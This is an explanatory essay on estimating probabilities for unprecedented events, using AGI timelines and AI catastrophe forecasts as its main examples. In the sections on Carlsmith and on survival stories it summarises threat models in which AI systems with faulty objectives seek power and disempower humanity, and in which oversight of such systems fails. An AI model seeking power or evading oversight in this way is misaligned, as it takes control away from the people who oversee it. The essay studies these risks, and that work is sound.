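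Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The replies named ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. Its participants had placed bets that broke the rule about narrower and broader events, but with imaginary money. An older experiment with real money had a similar result. Neither tested whether people would keep making such bets once a trader exploited them. Arkes and colleagues even found a study of more than 800 people working through 72 problems in which those who were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average.

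Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence doesn't settle the matter. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have found nothing and been unable to publish. Their literature search for money pumps was also poorly suited to the betting argument about credences, because it included the phrase "Dutch book" only in combination with words for transitivity. It could easily have missed a study of people whose probabilities don't add up to 1.

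The trading experiments are less reassuring about AI than about lottery tickets. Participants became more coherent because they lost money several times in quick succession at first. Two ministries with different credences don't get that feedback, because nobody charges the government the $6 billion.

According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument shows that a person with faulty preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face. The argument doesn't require anyone to have actually lost money this way, just as an engineer can find a fault in a bridge that would collapse under a heavy lorry even if no heavy lorry ever crosses it. Gigerenzer would ask how often such situations occur, and whether correcting the preferences would make the person's decisions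 worse in other ways.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, is closer to Gigerenzer here than one might expect. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he wrote that it is more important to be accurate than to be consistent. A baseball player who tried to calculate probabilities for where the ball will land would probably catch fewer balls than one who relied on instinct. Yudkowsky still thinks the laws of probability govern the player's situation, much as the laws of physics do, but that using them often requires too much calculation for a human being. He therefore rejects the idea that people should make up probabilities just to avoid Dutch books.

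### Does every action imply a probability?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, defended the use of credences in a series of posts that includes *Knightian uncertainty*. He was answering a man he calls Sir Percy, who could say only that his credence in a certain coin landing heads was between 40% and 60%. Soares told him that calling this uncertainty "Knightian" makes no difference in the end, because Sir Percy has to turn all his uncertainty into a credence to act. Refusing a bet, waiting, and gathering more information are also actions, and each may turn out well or badly.

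Soares thinks people use "Knightian uncertainty" to describe the ordinary limits of a reasoner with finite time, memory and imagination. One limit is that the reasoner can't think of every hypothesis, so something she never considered may upset her forecast. As an example, Soares supposes that his credence in a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years is 50%. He expects surprises, so he asks whether the average surprise would make a cure easier or harder to find, and raises or lowers his credence accordingly.

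If he can't tell, he leaves his credence at 50% but expects it to change a lot as he learns more. This is coherent as long as he can't predict the direction of the change. For example, he may think his credence in 35 years is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, since these average to 50%.

Two people can therefore share a credence and respond very differently to evidence. Suppose one person has watched a coin land heads in 500 out of 1,000 tosses, while another has never seen it tossed and considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give it a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. If they then see ten heads in a row, the first person should move to about 50.5% and the second to about 92%. Soares would say that the second person's credences fully capture her ignorance, which shows in how far she would move and how much she would pay to see a few tosses before betting.

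The other limit is a failure of introspection. Soares would guess that a *Tyrannosaurus* skeleton is between 66 and 67 million years old, but he would be annoyed if someone asked him to bet on the minute of the animal's birth, because his estimate isn't that precise. If the survival of the world depended on how well he picked the minute, though, he says he would pick it as well as he could. In his view, the number is imprecise because people have poor access to their own judgment, but they should still use the judgment they can access.

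*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* gives a related reply to a writer who thinks it arbitrary to settle on any precise number when the considerations conflict. It argues that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to make things worse, even though we may not know how to determine the exact figure.

People can and must choose without precise knowledge, but their choices don't necessarily imply precise probabilities. Suppose a manager can spend $1 million on a test that would avert a loss of $20 million if an AI system has a certain fault. If she maximizes expected value and orders the test, her credence in the fault must be at least 5%. If she then declines to spend $1 million on a test that would avert a loss of $10 million from the same fault, her credence can't be above 10%. Her two decisions are consistent with any credence from 5% to 10%. More decisions might narrow the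 range, but she will never face enough of them to reduce it to a single number.

If the manager had declined the first test and ordered the second, no probability would fit her choices. A rationalist could tell her she was making a mistake, and would be right if money is all she cares about. But he would then be relying on the argument for coherence, and couldn't claim that she had a hidden probability all along. Sir Percy also needed no single credence, because he chose the act with the best worst case across his range. Soares objects to that rule, but his objection is about how people should choose, and doesn't show that everyone who acts already has a number in mind.

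### The use of made-up numbers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, defended invented figures in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He describes a student who refused to estimate the chance that his computer would break down in a given month, because he would only be making the number up. Alexander answers that a made-up 5% still reflects the knowledge that computers seldom break. Even if the real chance is 20%, a guess of 5% has a squared error of about 0.02, compared with an average of 0.17 for a number picked at random between 0% and 100%.

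It is easy to do better than a random number, and Alexander concedes that sensible people compare invented figures with their ordinary judgment. He makes that comparison with a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with about 95 of the other 990. The chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is therefore 8 in 103, or 7.8%, but most doctors put it at around 80%.

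If a doctor forgets how common the disease is and guesses 3% instead of 1%, the same calculation gives her about 20%. If she guesses 10%, she gets 48%, which is still closer to the truth than the usual intuitive answer. Alexander concludes that correct arithmetic with an invented input is often more accurate than unaided judgment. He also mentions an experiment in which people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, an error they would have avoided by multiplying.

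In the screening puzzle, though, only one input is invented. The doctor knows how accurate the test is because it was measured on many women. Gigerenzer has long taught doctors to solve such puzzles by counting people, as in the calculation above, and would class this one as a problem of risk. Someone estimating the probability of AI catastrophe may have to invent every input, and the errors can all be in the same direction. If she thinks a catastrophe requires five steps and gives each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, she gets 3%. If each step should have had 80%, the answer is 33%, so moderate errors at each step have made her estimate about ten times too low.

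Yudkowsky had objected to a calculation of this kind five years before Alexander's essay. Physicists had published papers arguing that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks put the chance of a mistake in the theory, model or calculations at 1 in 1,000 or more, and gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the accelerator would destroy the world if there was a mistake. He multiplied the two to get at least a one in a million chance of destroying the world, and thought that nobody should switch the machine on.

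Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument in words, but he thought the numbers gave it undeserved authority. They also made it seem that another safety paper might change the result, although the speaker could have made the same claim about any paper. He preferred to discuss a general rule, such as banning every physics experiment whose safety argument might contain an error, because people would then think of past experiments and what would be lost under such a ban. He advised that "numbers should come from numbers" and that someone with only a vague feeling should usually leave it as a feeling, since the brain may handle it better in that form.

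He admitted that his judgments were inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the accelerator did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the accelerator will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He declined to change either judgment until he knew which was wrong, and compared forcing them to agree to scribbling on two maps to make them match.

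The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky. He replied that most reasoning about social questions doesn't start from numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would forbid him to put a number on most of what he thinks about. Hanson recommended making up a number and revising it as soon as it fits badly with one's other numbers. He thought the main danger was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of.

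Alexander claims less than his title suggests. He wants the calculation as a second opinion, from a process that has no common sense but also lacks the usual human biases. He warns that arithmetic can persuade someone to give all her money to a cult that offers a tiny chance of an enormous reward, and that ordinary intuition is good at preventing this. One reader, James Goulding, objected that people who hear "5%" will assume the speaker got it from a technical manual, whereas if they hear "a fairly small chance" they will know he hasn't looked into the matter. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers clearly, and that it's better to repeat the calculation with different inputs and see whether the conclusion changes.

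Numbers are most useful for finding out where two people disagree. Suppose Anna gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and Ben gives it 50%, and that both learn of a dangerous fault that engineers found and repaired. Each can use the rule

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable this news is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. If both choose a ratio of 2, Anna's odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, or 9.5%, and Ben's go from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. They still disagree, but they now know that they interpret the news in the same way and differ only in their priors. If Anna sees the repair as a sign that people can keep AI under control, she may choose a ratio of 1/2, and her credence will fall to 2.6%. They could then argue about why the same event moves them in opposite directions.

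They can't use the formula to work out which ratio is right. If they had simply agreed that there was "a serious risk", though, they might not have noticed that one of them considered it ten times as likely as the other did. Numbers can reveal this disagreement even if neither is accurate, so most of Yudkowsky's criticism doesn't apply to this benefit. But outsiders will trust the numbers too much if they mistake them for measurements.

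### What a stated probability includes

Even a clearly labelled number can mislead people who don't know what the speaker has included in it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), distinguishes two ways of reporting a credence. Under inside-view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they cannot identify. Somebody who can't imagine any future in which humans cooperate with aliens might put the chance of cooperation near 0% under inside-view norms, and at 10%, 20% or 30% under Knightian norms.

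Ngo favours the Knightian convention for subjects in which people may be asking the wrong question. Someone 200 years ago who tried to predict which science would be moving fastest in 2023 would have considered all the sciences they knew and could imagine, and would almost certainly have missed computer science. Other questions are ambiguous in ways that nobody notices at the time. A person who asked in 1923 whether humans would be extinct in 1,000 years might not have known whether a future in which all humans are digital would count as extinction.

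The two conventions can make a conversation unproductive. Ngo imagines one person who says her credence in an AI catastrophe is 90% and another who replies that nobody can predict the future that well. They argue about how much anyone can know and never discuss why she expects a catastrophe. This happened repeatedly in Ngo's debate with Yudkowsky. Ngo suggests she instead say that she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive, or that 90% is her inside view. A listener can then examine her reasons and make his own allowance for what she may have missed.

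The size of that allowance doesn't determine its effect. If u is the chance that the model is badly wrong, m is the probability the model gives, and f is the probability one would give without it, then

overall probability = (1 − u) × m + u × f.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of catastrophe (m) and has a 30% chance of being wrong (u). If the probability of catastrophe when the model is wrong (f) is 10%, the overall probability is 66%, but if f is also 90%, the overall probability stays at 90%. Someone who admits that her model may be wrong therefore needs separate grounds to become more optimistic. Several readers made this point in reply to Ngo. One said he was more pessimistic because he found it hard to predict when and how people would develop advanced AI, and he thought it was difficult to make a system safe if you can't predict even basic things about it.

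Ngo notes that people often skip the question of f. He thinks the best report would have the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", but in practice people add the Z to "false" and put the burden of proof on whoever claims the event will happen. In the example, this would give 63% for catastrophe, but if the question were whether humanity will survive, it would give 7% for survival, because the 30% would then count against survival. Ngo calls the habit unprincipled, and it is one of his reasons for not reporting credences in such domains.

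### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Ngo's Z% is what philosophers of science call a catch-all hypothesis. It covers every possibility that a person has not listed, so that her credences can add up to 100% even though her list is incomplete. Suppose a forecaster gives these credences for the effects of advanced AI:

| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| Large benefits without a disaster | 48% |
| Progress stalls | 24% |
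| AI systems seize power by force | 8% |
| Something else | 20% |

She then reads about an outcome that was not on her list, in which no system seizes power but people gradually hand over so many decisions that they lose control. She gives it 5% and takes this from "something else", which falls to 15%. The other credences stay at 48%, 24% and 8%, in the ratio 6:3:1, because she has learned nothing that favours one of those outcomes over another.

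The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory of such changes in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person who rules out one possibility distributes its probability among the rest, in proportion to what they already had. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a person who discovers a new possibility takes its probability from the old ones, keeping the ratios between them the same. If she starts with 60%, 30% and 10% and gives the new outcome 20%, she multiplies the others by 0.8 to get 48%, 24% and 8%. The original theory has no catch-all, because the person doesn't suspect that anything is missing. Karni and Vierø later added a version for people who know that their list may be incomplete.

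Neither version tells her how much credence to give the new outcome. The rule about ratios can also fail, as the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In one of their examples, you see your partner, who had told you she was working late that evening, enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. This innocent explanation should make you consider an affair less likely relative to friendship, which changes the ratio between two possibilities you had already considered.

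The same could happen to the forecaster. She might have put a seizure of power at 8% because she saw no other explanation for some odd behaviour in a test. If somebody then pointed out a harmless cause, she should lower the 8% as well as the catch-all. Keeping the ratios between her old credences fixed makes sense only when the new possibility has no bearing on her reasons for them.

A catch-all also makes it difficult to update on evidence. To use Bayes' rule, she needs to know how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and "something else" is too vague to give her that number. Suppose an observation has a probability of 50% if AI brings large benefits, 25% if progress stalls and 10% if AI systems seize power. If she assumes 10% under "something else", her credence in large benefits rises from 48% to 73%, and the catch-all shrinks to 6%. If she assumes 90%, her credence in large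 benefits rises only to about 49%, and the catch-all grows to 37%. In both cases, she considers large benefits four times as likely as a stall. She can therefore compare the outcomes she has listed without knowing how probable the observation is under "something else", but she can't say how probable each outcome is.

Some rationalists think that standard Bayesian methods need repair here. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents a theory that builds on imprecise probability to handle cases where the truth lies outside every hypothesis a reasoner can consider. Soares instead treats "something I haven't thought of" as one more hypothesis. He says a bounded reasoner should give it a high credence and put a high value on anything that expands her list of hypotheses.

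The forecaster still has to say why she chose 20% and not 2% or 60%. In some fields she could calculate the probability. If a biologist catches 100 butterflies at random and 20 of them belong to species that she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. The British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out this method, which relies on species caught once being similar to those not yet caught. The biologist learns something about the species missing from her list without knowing what they are. But the biologist has 100 draws from the same population, while the forecaster has only one history of AI.

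Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), suggest a looser form of the same idea. People can't know what they are unaware of, but they can learn from experience when they tend to overlook things. A doctor who has often found that a rare disease caused puzzling symptoms has reason to keep "something else" among the possible diagnoses. If a forecaster had made 50 lists of possible outcomes for new technologies, and 10 of them left out what happened, she would have reason to start with a 20% probability that her next list will miss the actual outcome. Ngo similarly proposes judging a model by the kind of evidence behind it, such as how long the person who holds it has thought about the subject and how many of its predictions have come true.

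Such a record supports the 20% only if her list about AI is as complete as the earlier lists were, and it may not be, because AI may be stranger than the technologies she practised on. She also can't use the record to decide how much of the 20% to count as catastrophe. Before she read about the gradual loss of control, her probability of AI catastrophe was 8% if none of the unlisted outcomes were catastrophic and 28% if all of them were. She could narrow that range by asking, as Soares did about Alzheimer's disease, whether surprises tend to help or harm. Past surprises in technology include both antibiotics and nuclear weapons, so the answer depends on which ones she considers similar to AI.

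## How is a probability calculated for an event that has never happened?

To estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, a forecaster can count each year without the event as a trial in which it didn't happen, break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities, or take an existing estimate and correct it for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. The arithmetic is simple in all three cases, but each calculation needs an input that the forecaster must supply by judgment, and a different judgment can make the answer several times higher or lower.

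### Counting the years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, before the first day, every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

His reasoning also works for an event that has never happened. Let p be the unknown chance of success in each trial. If p is 10%, the probability of 70 failures in a row is 0.9⁷⁰, or about 0.06%. If p is 1%, it is 49%. A run of 70 failures therefore makes high values of p very implausible but hardly counts against low ones. After n failures, the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it predicted those failures, is

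∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. An easy way to remember it is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then take the share of successes.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Most accounts date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If we count the 70 years from 1956 to 2025 as failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures is

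71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a 12.3% chance of AGI within ten years.

Davidson made the same calculation with 64 failures and got 20% by the end of 2036, but he thought this was too high. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people already knew this in 1956.

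He therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(N + n + k − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. After 70 failed years, the model gives these results:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next year | Chance within ten years |
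|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, AGI has an even chance of arriving within the first 299 years. Seventy years without AGI are therefore unsurprising and lower the yearly probability only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the initial choice of 1/300.

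Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from comparable cases. He listed 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects with a median duration of 75 years, and allowed for having picked successful ones. He also noted that a well-known mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. From the history of inventions that transformed work and society, he concluded that the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He favoured a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He considered all these arguments weak, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

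The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Someone using Laplace's rule in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 99% if she counted in months, 91% if she counted in years and 83% if she counted in two-year periods. The decades without AGI since then have almost removed this difference. Today, the rule gives 12.5% for the next ten years counting in months and 12.3% counting in years. Davidson avoids the problem by choosing the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, and calculating the first-trial probability from that.

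The estimate depends much more on whether a trial is a length of time or an amount of research. Suppose the total amount of AI research has doubled ten times since 1956 and will double five more times in the next ten years. A forecaster who treats each doubling as a trial has 10 failures and expects 5 more trials, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/16, or 31%. Davidson's own central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted the work of researchers and 15% when he counted computing power.

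The starting date has a similar effect. Davidson considered starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to that of the human brain first became affordable. With only 26 failures since then, Laplace's rule gives 27% for the next ten years. If we start with the industrial revolution in 1800, it gives 4%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the results are closer, at 3.0% and 1.9%, because each failure lowers the estimate less.

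In 2021 Davidson combined several versions of the model, using weights he chose by intuition, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by the end of 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because he deliberately left out what AI systems can do, which is the main evidence for forecasters who extend trends in capability. He asked what a person should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much labour and computing power the field was using, and that nobody had built AGI yet.

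One commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, an illustrated summary of the report, called the approach useless because AI research had no clear first trial to assign a probability to. Davidson agreed that research is not really a series of attempts with a constant chance of success. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave a much lower yearly chance of success at first, but after a few decades the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other, since neither model includes information about how many steps remain. That makes the result less sensitive to the form of the model, but it doesn't narrow down the first-trial probability.

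### The turkey and the unfinished bridge

Gigerenzer criticizes the rule of succession with a story about a turkey. On the turkey's first day, a man approaches and the turkey fears he will kill it, but he feeds it. He does the same on the second and third days. By Laplace's rule, the probability that he will feed it again is 2/3 after one day, 3/4 after two days, and 101/102, or 99%, after 100 days. If he slaughters the turkey for Thanksgiving the next day, he does so when it is most confident that he will feed it.

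A Bayesian would blame the turkey's assumptions, not its use of probability. Laplace's rule assumes that disaster is equally likely every day, whereas the man is following a plan. Suppose the turkey starts with a 30% credence that he is fattening it for a dinner on day 101. He would bring food on each of the first 100 days whether or not he had this plan, so each meal has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the credence stays at 30%. But the turkey could reason this way only if it knew about Thanksgiving dinners, and Gigerenzer's point is that it doesn't. In his view, people make the same mistake when they treat uncertainty as known risk.

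A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose engineers need 1,000 days to build a bridge. On the evening of day 999, an observer who has counted only the days on which the bridge was unfinished gives them a 1 in 1,001 chance of finishing the next day, her lowest estimate since they started.

With AI, she could make both mistakes at once. She would lower her probability of AGI after every year without it, even if researchers were getting steadily closer. She would also lower her probability of an AI catastrophe after every year without one, even if none had happened only because nobody had built a system capable of causing it.

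Laplace's rule also gives the same number to every event that has not yet happened. AGI and a catastrophe caused by AGI would both get 1.4% for next year, although the second requires the first. If the forecaster lists 100 mutually exclusive forms a catastrophe could take next year, each gets 1.4% and the total is 139%. She can avoid this by choosing much lower first-trial probabilities for the narrower events, but she must already have a view of how likely a catastrophe is to choose them.

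### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

A forecaster can use her knowledge of an event's causes by dividing the event into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) did this for one route to an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On this route, people build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain and keep power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems have faulty objectives, which lead some of them to take power from humans.

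Carlsmith assigned a credence to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier premises are true. The last two columns of the table show the effect of lowering or raising every credence by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
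| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
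| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

No single change in the table is large, and people who differ by 10 points on one of these questions might say they roughly agree, but together the changes make the final estimates differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith called his 5% highly unstable and wrote that his main aim was to set out the arguments so that others could debate them. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%. Doubling the original figure would only require raising the two credences of 40% to 57%.

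The table also shows that uncertainty about the inputs can change the best estimate as well as the range. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's credences but thinks it equally likely that all six are 10 points too high or that all six are 10 points too low. Her estimate should rise from 5.1% to 7.1%, the average of 1.6% and 12.7%. Independent errors would barely change the estimate, but someone who underestimates how hard it is to control an AI system's objectives will probably be wrong about the third, fourth and fifth premises together.

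A long chain of steps can also give a low probability just because it is long. People seldom give any step a probability close to 100%, so each added step lowers the product, even if it adds little to what the earlier steps already imply. Carlsmith addressed this problem in an appendix, where he divided the same route into three broader premises and again got about 5%. This is some evidence that the number of steps did not produce his result, but he chose both sets of probabilities and could easily have made them agree.

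His figure covers one route and one deadline. It leaves out AI catastrophes that people cause on purpose, for example, and anything that happens after 2070. His 5% is therefore a lower limit on his probability of AI catastrophe from all causes. If he gave the other routes together a 10% chance in the cases where his six premises don't all come true, the total would be

5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%,

and most of it would come from routes that he had not analysed.

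### Multiplying the ways in which survival fails

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive. Under technical plateau, scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. Under cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. Under alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under oversight, some systems have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

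Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(no alignment) × P(no oversight),

where each probability assumes that the earlier stories have failed. If every story has a 50% chance of success, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If every story has a 10% chance, it is 66%, and with 90% it is 0.01%. The pessimist gives each story one ninth of the optimist's chance, but ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times as high.

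They use the model to argue that a low estimate requires a lot of confidence. Suppose a person gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. For her probability of destruction to be 5% or less, alignment and oversight must have at least a 75% chance of saving humanity in the remaining 20% of cases. This is a useful check on someone who dismisses the danger without saying which of the four stories she is relying on. It doesn't show that her confidence is wrong, since she may think one of the stories is very likely.

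The 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% are probabilities of different outcomes over different periods. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They do not count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in private. Carlsmith considers the period up to 2070 and counts only permanent disempowerment that destroys humanity's potential.

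Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that forecasters who list routes to catastrophe tend to underestimate its probability because they may miss some, while those who list ways to survive tend to overestimate it for the same reason. Dung suggests using the first method for a lower limit and the second for an upper limit. But these are limits only if the probabilities assigned to the listed steps are correct. Combining Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% with the 6.25% above would give a lower limit higher than the upper one.

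*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, raises a different objection to the model. It argues that the four survival stories are more closely connected than multiplying four 50% chances implies. For example, two companies might each have a 50% chance of sending a boat to a stranded sailor. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that neither boat comes is 25%. If the only thing that could stop either boat is the same storm, that chance is 50%. Likewise, if the four survival stories always succeeded or failed together, the chance of destruction would be 50% instead of 6.25%.

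The formula can handle such connections, because each probability already assumes that the earlier stories have failed. Grossi's concern is that a person who picks 50% out of ignorance will forget to make that assumption. He expects people to rely on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which works only if the supervising systems are themselves aligned. Once alignment has failed, this form of oversight is no longer available. If it made up half of the 50% chance he had given to oversight, only 25% remains, and the probability of destruction rises to

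0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

He adds that a ban on powerful AI is a crude form of oversight, which also cannot help once the ban has failed. That leaves only one of three equally likely forms, so oversight has a 17% chance of working, and the calculated probability is 10.4%.

Grossi's numbers are not quite consistent. He assumes that alignment would guarantee successful oversight by AI systems, so if alignment has a 50% chance, this form of oversight must have at least a 50% chance. But he gives it only 25%, because he splits the probability of oversight in half. He also acknowledges relying on the controversial principle that possibilities should be given equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. His exact results therefore deserve little weight, but he has a good reason for thinking that 50% is too high for oversight once alignment has failed.

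He also argues that trying to bring about one survival story can make another less likely. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, countries cut back on nuclear energy, and Grossi suggests that this slowed the development of safer reactors. A campaign to ban AI research could similarly fail and leave researchers with outdated methods of control. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a ban and, without one, a 50% chance that oversight works. Leaving the other stories aside, the probability of destruction is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If a campaign doubles the chance of a ban to 40% but lowers the chance that oversight works without one to 30%, the probability of destruction rises to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A single set of credences cannot show this effect, because it doesn't specify which policies people will try.

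Grossi's last objection is about survival stories that nobody has thought of. If we add a fifth story called "something else" and give it a 50% chance, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If "something else" contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the probability falls to 0.4%. He concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving a number, or even a range, for the overall probability of destruction. We can only say how likely destruction is under a given assumption about the missing stories.

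In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's similar point that their method gives an upper limit. They would add a fifth story, in which many very powerful AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others, but they doubt that they have missed much. They compare themselves to someone who estimates whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. This comparison supports Grossi as much as it supports them, because a host knows why people miss parties from having seen many guests do it, while nobody has seen a civilization live alongside extremely powerful AI.

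### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even a calculation with well-measured inputs can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a scientific report does not tell us how likely a catastrophe is. It tells us how likely the catastrophe is if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

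This formula has the same form as the one for Ngo's inside view, but Ord and colleagues use it to examine very small probabilities. Suppose a report gives a one in a billion chance of a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues use the same figures as the speaker whom Yudkowsky criticized: a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term, for a sound argument, is about one in a billion, and the second, for a flawed one, is one in a million. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and if the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

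The smaller a calculated probability is, the less it affects the overall estimate of risk, because the argument behind it could be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for this figure is flawed, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is about 1 in a billion. It would be about the same if Mangano had said 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁶⁰.

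To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three groups. An astronomer who calculates whether an asteroid will hit the Earth relies on a theory of gravity, on a model that includes some planets and leaves out others, and on the calculation itself. If mistakes in the calculation are unrelated to the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

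Error rates in science and medicine give a rough idea of how often careful work goes wrong. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1% to 2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. None of these figures measures how often a risk analysis reaches a badly wrong conclusion, since many rounding errors are harmless and some serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But the figures do make it hard to believe that a complicated argument has only a one in a billion chance of being flawed.

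Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to judge. They argue that practically any reasonable value for it will still raise an estimate of one in a billion, because an estimate that low has almost no room to fall. The same correction lowers a calculated probability very close to 100%. A small chance of error makes little difference to estimates in the middle of the range, and might change 10% to 10.001%.

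This also answers Yudkowsky's complaint that one could make the same claim about any number of safety papers. A second paper reduces the doubt if its argument would fail for different reasons. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If we again assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe when both are flawed, this possibility adds one in a billion to the total probability, compared with one in a million for a single argument. A second paper based on the same theory as the first would help much less.

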